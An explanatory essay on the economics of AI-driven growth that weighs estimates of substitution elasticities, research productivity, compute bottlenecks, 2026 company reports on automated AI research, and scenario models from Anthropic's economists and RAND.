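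Past estimates of σ may remain more reliable than those of ε, because σ measures how readily people accept more of one thing in place of another. Cheaper software doesn't make a legal opinion a better substitute for a working boiler, for example. As long as some necessary tasks still need people, a low σ will limit growth however high ε becomes.

Jones answers the claim that this time is different by pointing out that engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet were also useful almost everywhere, yet American growth stayed close to its 2% trend. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than before, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans. Oberfield and Raval's results also support Jones, since they show that ε in American manufacturing fell slightly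 between 1972 and 2007, while computers were spreading through factories.

This is a good reason to doubt that ε will rise soon just because AI is impressive. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly everything. Engines and harvesters took over physical effort, and people moved into work that needed language and judgement. AI is now taking over some of that work too, including programming. Jones himself gives Uber driving as an example of a job in which AI could do every task, and he expects drivers' wages to fall. The two sides disagree less about past elasticities than about how many jobs AI will be able to do entirely, like driving, and how many will still need people for some tasks, like radiology.

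### What would show the elasticity changing

Repeating Oberfield and Raval's comparison would be the clearest way to tell whether ε had risen above 1. At present, plants in high-wage areas spend a larger share of their costs on labour than similar plants elsewhere. If ε rose above 1, they would spend a smaller share, because they would replace enough workers with capital to more than offset the higher wage. The comparison would be more informative for law firms and call centres than for factories.

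If AI's share of national income kept rising while AI got cheaper, that would be another sign that capital easily replaces labour. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell 27% a year from 2013 to 2024. If the elasticity were 0.5 and firms found no new uses for AI, each year's price fall would cut AI's share of income by about 15%. The stock of AI hardware grew about 85% a year from 2018 to 2024, far more than would be expected with that elasticity. But computing's share also rose at first, so the test is whether AI's share keeps rising once most firms have adopted it. Income from using AI is a better measure than investment, which can grow before AI brings any benefit.

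A very fast fall in the labour share would be easy to notice. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, it drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, almost twice the fall across the whole American economy between 1970 and 2011. Wages for work that AI can't do would then help us estimate σ. In the same scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher, because with σ at 0.5 the remaining human work becomes scarce and valuable. If electricians' and nurses' pay didn't rise as cognitive work became cheap, either σ would be higher than these models assume or machines would have started to do their jobs too.

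## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI can find them

Progress would slow down if each advance made the next one much harder to find, even if machines could replace every researcher. The parameter β measures how much harder, and economists estimate it by comparing growth with the research effort behind it.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple ratio:

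research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

For the whole American economy, the top of the ratio is TFP growth. The bottom is national investment in intellectual property products divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. The investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

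Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working paper) find that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for individual technologies because some economists had argued that totals like these are misleading. If a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, the number working on each might not rise, and research on each could be as productive as ever. The density of transistors on a chip has grown about 35% a year for decades, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also studied crop yields, new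 drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales of listed companies. Research productivity fell in almost every case, including in more than 85% of the companies.

### From research productivity to β

In the idea production function with λ = 1, research productivity equals A^(−β). When technology improves by 1%, research productivity falls by β percent, so

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

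For chips, the ratio is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is a little over 5% divided by about 1.5%. The economy-wide figure is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published article. The growth models described earlier use 3.1.

| Field | Change in research productivity, a year | β |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
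| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% | 4.5 or 7.2 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −4.4% or −7.3% | 3.8 or 6.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% or −6.1% | 3.7 or 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% | −0.9 or 2.5 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% | – |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% | – |
| Sales of listed companies, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

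Where a row has two figures, they come from different ways of counting the research. The medical rows have no β because their output is not a growth rate.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest positive β. Productivity fell quickly because companies kept adding researchers and the technology advanced so far, not because each advance made the next one much harder. This weakens the Foundation for American Innovation's objection that ideas are getting harder to find, since falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero. If AI did all the research in a field, and better technology supplied proportionally more AI research, growth would explode unless β were at least 1. Most of the crop estimates are well above 1, but the chip estimate is well below it.

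### How the count of researchers changes the answer

The estimates depend heavily on how research effort is measured. In the cancer row, research productivity takes 116 years to halve if effort is measured by scientific publications, but only 12 if it is measured by clinical trials. For cotton, the choice of measure even determines whether research productivity rises or falls.

The economy-wide figure has similar problems. It leaves out research done abroad, although American firms use foreign ideas, and it attributes all TFP growth to research, although some comes from moving workers and capital to better firms. Bloom and colleagues also mention that companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without producing much new technology. The slowdown in TFP growth also affects the estimate of β. Assuming steady TFP growth, the 4.3% yearly growth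 in research effort alone would give a β of about 2.9.

The choice of λ has little effect on predicted long-run growth, which depends on the ratio λ/β. Setting λ to 0.75 instead of 1, to allow for duplicated work, lowers β from 3.4 to about 2.6, so the ratio stays at about 0.29.

The Foundation for American Innovation also cites Thomas Philippon, who finds that American TFP has risen by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages, with a single break around 1930. If so, some of the fall in research productivity would come from expressing growth in percentages. Bloom and colleagues concede that it might have been more accurate to ask in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But at 1.5% a year, TFP only about tripled over the period, so each researcher's output fell more than tenfold even in absolute terms.

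These uncertainties don't change the general result much. The 65% automation threshold calculated earlier, which leaves out separate effects on software and hardware, would be 55% if β were 2 and 75% if it were 5. For software, where β may be close to 1, a much smaller error in β could reverse the answer.

### Estimates for software

Studies of software usually report the return to research, λ/β, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. With a fixed set of chips, fully automated software research accelerates only if this return is above 1.

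Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), applied the same law of motion to several kinds of software. Davidson and colleagues list the results in their note on whether automated AI research would accelerate:

| Software | Return to research, λ/β | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition (training efficiency) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
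| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Only the image-recognition estimate is about training AI models. All four measure efficiency, meaning how much less computation a program needs for the same result, so they leave out improvements that let AI do something new. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, that includes such improvements and is lowered to account for limited experiments. Another review they cite gives a range of 0.5 to 2.

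They also estimate the return for chip technology, starting from a historical figure of about 5. They reduce this to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs, double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. These are rough judgements, but the chip figure stays well above 1 at every step, while the software range includes values both above and below 1.

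Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use newer data on AI companies. When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. They take both to be tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

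Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to move the return a long way. The last column below keeps research input tripling every year:

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain a year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 |
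| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort has also become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that computing counts as research effort, total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and the return on it is lower unless algorithms are also improving faster.

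### More AI researchers or better ones

Describing the returns to research with a single number assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

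Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the research output of a unit of computing on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and AI supplies no extra labour. An explosion therefore needs both

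λη/β > 1 and λμ / ((1−σ)β) > 1

where η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in technology, and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do.

For efficiency, Tadepalli uses existing estimates of algorithmic progress. For capability, he starts from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in 50% of attempts, and finds that this length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length to estimate how quickly the tasks that only humans can do disappear.

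The return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52). Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and an explosion happens in 49%. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more than half of the uncertainty. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress is slowest, but happens 85% of the time in the fifth where it is fastest.

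Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which is high compared with the evidence in the previous section. If σ were 0.3 and nothing else changed, the capability return would fall to about 1.9, still above the efficiency return. The 49% figure is therefore less sensitive to σ than most results in this field. But it depends on a model that includes the computing needed to run AI researchers and leaves out the computing they need for experiments, which is a large omission.

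### Whether AI research can do without more computing

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. More thinking could make up for fewer experiments if researchers chose them better or learned more from small ones. But if new methods have to be tested on models close to the largest size, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

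Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of chips is fixed. The condition for explosive growth in the quality of algorithms is then:

- λ/β above 1, if the elasticity is above 1;
- λ/β above 1/(1−γ), if the elasticity is exactly 1, where γ is computing's weight in research;
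- β below zero, if the elasticity is below 1.

With γ at one-half, the middle condition requires a return of 2, above most estimates for software. The last condition is even stricter, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. If they did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is 0.5 and γ is one-half, unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort.

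*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used an elasticity of 1 and tested how its results would change if scientists were harder to replace. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They measured how much a company raises computing per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. They took headcounts from a commercial database, computing prices from rental rates, and wages from company accounts where available and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

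In the simpler version, the elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computing got much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it, so computing and staff look like substitutes. In the other version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

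Neither figure deserves much weight. Larger models worked better, so the companies had strong reasons to buy more computing whatever it cost relative to staff, which pushes the first estimate up. The second estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing and assumed it was always one-third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%.

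An experiment inside an AI company would give a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had already called for experiments in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

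Computing could also limit progress because some algorithms work well only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computing and A is the quality of algorithms. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect. The table gives this idea some support, since it shows faster progress at large scale. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large models because they expected computing to keep growing, and they might have found different ones if it had not.

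### What AI companies reported in 2026

Reports from AI companies clearly show that AI is doing more of the research, but they are much less clear on whether each unit of research input now produces more progress.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. The figure is a share of work done, so it does not measure how much faster research went. Under the formula for effective labour, the same staff would be worth 1.8 times as many researchers with σ at 0.5, or 1.5 times with σ at 0.3, if people spent no time on that 26% and Claude's labour were plentiful. Supervision and limited computing for experiments would reduce this gain.

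Self-reported gains are larger. Anthropic staff surveyed for the April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model said AI made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but code is a poor measure of ideas, since much of it may be routine. A more relevant test compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choice was better 64% of the time, versus 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

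Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition is

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

where 6.5 is the number of index points gained when the logarithm of effective computing rises by 1. With a return of 1, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold, the gain was 9% a point, which falls short. Meeting the condition would have taken roughly a twelvefold rise.

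The conclusion depends on the return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the return is 2.1 and each point has to add only 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. With a twofold rise in productivity, the gain is only 4% a point, which is too small either way. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current gain.

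Google DeepMind reported a measure closer to research output. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is good evidence against a large acceleration up to that point, but it doesn't show that AI contributed nothing. If ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress needs more research effort every year, and AI may have supplied part of the increase.

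In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His remark may reflect newer models, but he gave no measure of progress per unit of effort. The October report is therefore stronger evidence about the past, though the pattern may have changed since then.

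### Why mathematics may be different

Mathematics provides the most striking examples of AI finding new ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. In November, AI was used in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

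A success rate of about 9% from single prompts is a very high return on human effort. These results also count against the view that AI can only multiply the work of average researchers, because many experts had tried some of the problems and failed. The results are not yet enough to estimate β, which would require knowing how much computing each solution took and whether the next few hundred will take more. Mathematicians had accumulated unsolved problems for decades, so a new AI model might solve many of the easier ones at once and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model of AI research with this pattern, in which AI quickly solves all the problems up to a certain difficulty and needs to become more capable to solve harder ones.

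An idea's importance to mathematicians can also differ greatly from its effect on productivity. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) used a proof from an Anthropic model to overturn a long-standing belief about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The exponent on the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. Bloom and colleagues count ideas by how much they improve productivity, so a famous result can count as a very small idea.

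Mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because it needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power and near certainty. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the few that work. Much of AI research is also easy to check, but testing a new training method may take weeks on expensive chips. Similarly, in company reports, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress to come first in tasks that are easy to verify, and think other abilities could improve more slowly.

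The gains from improving those tasks can also run out if the tasks are only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI improves only one. Even if that step needed no computing, overall efficiency would just double.

The same problem affects research in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones, *Artificial intelligence in research and development*, which argues that extra computing becomes less valuable when the number of people doing the remaining tasks doesn't keep up. Suppose AI could do the work that makes up 80% of the cost of developing drugs, and clinical trials made up the rest. With σ at 0.5, even free and unlimited AI would raise research output at most fivefold unless trials became cheaper or faster. AI might achieve that by choosing better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail. But this wouldn't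 shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Mathematics has less of this delay, because a proof checker can confirm a theorem on the day a model finds it.

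## How quickly AI capability becomes output

A computer can confirm a new theorem within a day, but most of what people buy, such as housing, health care and transport, changes more slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They reject forecasts such as that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%. They do think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, and they call growth of 4–5% a year, more than double the usual rate, a reasonable baseline. Moll has bet $40,000 on a related claim, under terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

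### From levels to growth rates

Moll and Imas recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time, which sounds like a lot, requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. They expect most people who start this way to arrive at a much lower growth rate than people who guess the rate directly.

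They add that growth would rise gradually, so it would have to be above the average in the later years. The right-hand column shows how far above, if growth starts at 2% and rises by the same amount every year.

| Income after 15 years | Growth if constant | Growth in the final year if it climbs from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| 3 times | 7.6% | 13% |
| 4 times | 9.7% | 18% |
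| 10 times | 16.6% | 32% |

This makes the exercise less useful as an argument against double-digit growth. Anyone who expects incomes to triple by 2041 on a gradual path is also predicting growth above 10% from about 2037. Thinking in income levels guards against careless forecasts, but it doesn't help to decide which level is right.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown more than 10% a year. They could copy factories and products that already existed elsewhere, which the leading economies can't do. But their builders, power companies and governments coped with double-digit growth, so construction and administration don't by themselves rule out such growth.

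### Testing the five assumptions

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, for the same reason as the robot model described earlier. They argue that this would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
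- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

The formula for effective labour gives an idea of how much automation would be enough. Growth of 10% a year for 15 years multiplies output by 4.2. Ordinary growth of 2% would supply a factor of 1.35, so automation has to supply the remaining 3.1. Suppose AI does part of today's human work at almost no cost, and investors add enough capital to keep its return steady. AI then has to take over this much of human work within the 15 years:

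| σ | If displaced workers all move to the remaining jobs | If none of them can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 93% |

Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of American workers, according to Korinek and colleagues. Automating all of that work would support 15 years of 10% growth only if many displaced workers found other jobs. Otherwise, machines would also have to do much of the physical work. A single year of growth above 10% would require far less automation.

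AI could make it easier for workers to change jobs by simplifying the jobs that remain. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on two earlier technologies. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so more people could do it, and employment grew while wages fell. Accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so clerks' wages rose but fewer people qualified for the work.

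Automating whole jobs is also slower than automating tasks. *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?* (Varun, 2026), a data scientist's blog post, gives the example of moving a dashboard to a new data system. AI can at least double the speed of some steps, such as working out why two database queries return different results. But the project also takes meetings with engineers, a colleague's review, and help from another team when the system lacks a feature. If those steps take half the project's time, doubling the speed of the rest shortens the project by a quarter, and a tenfold speed-up shortens it by 45%.

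Notes from a Princeton webinar place most careers in this "messy middle", where jobs combine thinking with social and physical tasks, and only a few percent of jobs in a purely algorithmic economy. These shares are judgements about work as people organise it now. If the engineers and reviewers in Varun's example were also AI agents, much of the waiting would disappear.

The assumption about spending is harder to satisfy. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Imas expects spending to move towards goods and services that customers want partly because people provide them. Pascual Restrepo of Yale also expects people to keep most of their work, but does not think this would hold growth back. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that AI could do most jobs but will never replace them, because they aren't important enough to automate.

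As with Baumol's string quartet, whether human work slows growth depends on whether people keep buying it once it becomes relatively expensive. Low estimates of σ suggest they would, which favours Moll and Imas's view.

Automation can replace most workers without causing a shortage of buyers, because the income from automated production still goes to somebody. Total demand holds up if the owners of machines spend that income or use it to buy more machines, but falls short if they try to save more than firms want to invest. The worry about a shortage of buyers is an old one. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that a mass-production economy must decline once machines take most jobs, because its workers are also its customers.

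Saving also determines how fast the stock of machines can grow. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which the gap between the two growth rates comes entirely from how saving responds to automation.

Cyber incidents look like a weaker limit. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so incidents would have to destroy more than $300 billion of output a year to lower it by 1%. A constant loss of that size reduces growth only in the year it begins. To lower growth by a percentage point every year, the damage would have to increase by 1% of GDP each year. Attacks could do more harm indirectly, if firms stopped letting AI agents handle payments, customer data or machinery.

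Double-digit growth doesn't require explosive technology growth, though that would help. In the robot model, cheap machines are enough. Moll and Imas themselves mention that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth in its "extreme" scenario, where AI raises the general stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Insisting on all five assumptions therefore makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is. The scenario does assume that AI improves very fast, which would probably require AI to do much of the research on AI.

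### Three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute

The extreme scenario is one of three in the Anthropic Institute working paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents the model as the work of the company's economics team. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* identifies Korinek and McCrory as Anthropic economists, and Jones also works at Anthropic. The forecasts therefore come from people with a stake in the technology, but the paper lists every input, so others can substitute their own. The economists don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

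The model divides human work into single performances of a task, such as one contract review. AI can help a worker do it, which the paper calls augmentation, or do it alone, which is automation. To a first approximation,

TFP gain = labour share × share of human work AI can affect × fraction of it done with AI × gain each time

This has the same structure as Acemoglu's calculation. In the "substantial" scenario it gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3% by 2030. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity.) The scenarios use these inputs:

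| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI (the product) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in productivity when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation as a share of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

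All three start in mid-2026, when the paper puts the share of human work done with AI at about 1.4%. The gain from using AI starts, in logarithms, at about a quarter of what Anthropic had estimated from Claude conversations. This correction is sensible for the reasons given earlier. The 2030 values are assumptions.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and its speed greatly affects when the gains arrive. In the extreme scenario, people's use of AI rises from 10% to 60% of the work it can affect in three and a half years. At the modest scenario's speed, reaching 60% would take about 11 years. Slow adoption can therefore postpone the gains until the late 2030s without reducing them.

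Whether AI automates tasks or augments workers has almost no effect on the TFP gain, but it changes who receives the income. When AI takes over a task, all the wages once paid for it go to capital, even if the saving is small. New tasks for people offset some of this shift. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. In the modest scenario the recent pattern continues, and in the extreme one no new tasks appear.

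| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth, a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the path without AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the path without AI | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
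| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because automation makes capital more useful, so investors add more of it. In the substantial scenario, about five of the 8.3 points come from the larger capital stock.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher. The typical respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight sample tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do.

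In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Workers as a group could therefore buy about as much as they could without AI, so demand for the extra output has to come mainly from investment and capital owners. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI.

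Slow adjustment of wages hurts workers more than it hurts output. If pay in cognitive jobs immediately fell far enough for everyone to find work, it would be 42% lower than without AI, and GDP would be 36.6% higher instead of 32.4%. If pay adjusted very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but GDP would still be 29.2% higher.

### Where the capital would come from

Capital has a larger effect on output. The model summarises its supply in one number, the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage rise in the capital stock when the rental price of capital rises by 1%. Korinek and colleagues choose 3, half the long-run value implied by a 2022 paper by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. They also show what happens at other values:

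| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (their choice) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

When capital is scarce, AI systems compete for it with the equipment people use, which raises the price of capital. Owners of capital then receive some of the gain that would have gone to wages. With an elasticity of 1, average wages are lower than they would have been without AI.

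The paper concedes that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. It defends the choice by arguing that the extra capital is mostly computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

Without AI, the model's capital stock in 2030 is about $117 trillion, or 3.5 times GDP. By a rough calculation, the extreme scenario adds 56%, or about $65 trillion, nearly all of it in three and a half years. This requires around $19 trillion a year, half of GDP, on top of ordinary investment. The model doesn't separate chips from buildings, and chips have to earn more per dollar because they lose value faster. If the extra capital were all chips losing 30% of their value a year, about $21 trillion of them would provide the same services, but their owners would soon have to start replacing them. Either amount is so large that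 an elasticity of 1 looks more realistic for the extreme scenario. The same AI capabilities would then raise GDP by about a fifth rather than a third.

Some of the model's omissions work in the opposite direction. It leaves out research that improves AI and rapid progress in robotics, and the robotics omission is the main reason it stops at 2030. Robots could replace workers in the physical jobs that limit output, though they would also need investment. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises and any fall in demand caused by job losses. Axios adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development.

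Anthropic's account of the project describes unresolved criticisms from outside economists. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, or that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

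### AI tools and AI agents over 20 years

The choice between automation and augmentation matters more over longer periods, because agents that replace people can be copied. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates two versions of the American economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace both, and people can make as many copies of it as their computing power allows.

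Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its GDP in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme simulations pull up both averages. The median gap in growth is 2.6 points, which over 20 years would make Agent World only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows 0.2 points a year faster than the economy would without AI.

The result depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing can run and how much people invest in computing. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster than Agent World because the agents are inefficient and have too little computing power. Consistent with the weak-links argument, partial automation of research brings small gains, but where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045.

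Sytsma's model defines Tool World as an economy limited by human population growth, so it is better evidence of the size of the gap between Tool World and Agent World than of whether a gap exists. It also assumes that developers make the agents safe and that the transition has no major costs. The adoption delays in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios would make Agent World's lead in 2045 smaller.

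### Which delays AI could shorten

Organisational delays are the easiest for AI to reduce. AI agents can take over whole sequences of work as well as single steps, and founders can build a new firm around them without reorganising an old one. Some delays would remain because people want someone to be accountable. A hospital may need a doctor's signature, and a city may take a year to approve a data centre even if AI writes the application in a minute. The Princeton notes predict faster TFP growth in societies that are better at restructuring their organisations and politics around AI.

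Moving workers between occupations takes longer. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job switches between cognitive and other occupations. AI can teach people and simplify some jobs, but an office worker still needs practice and a licence to become an electrician.

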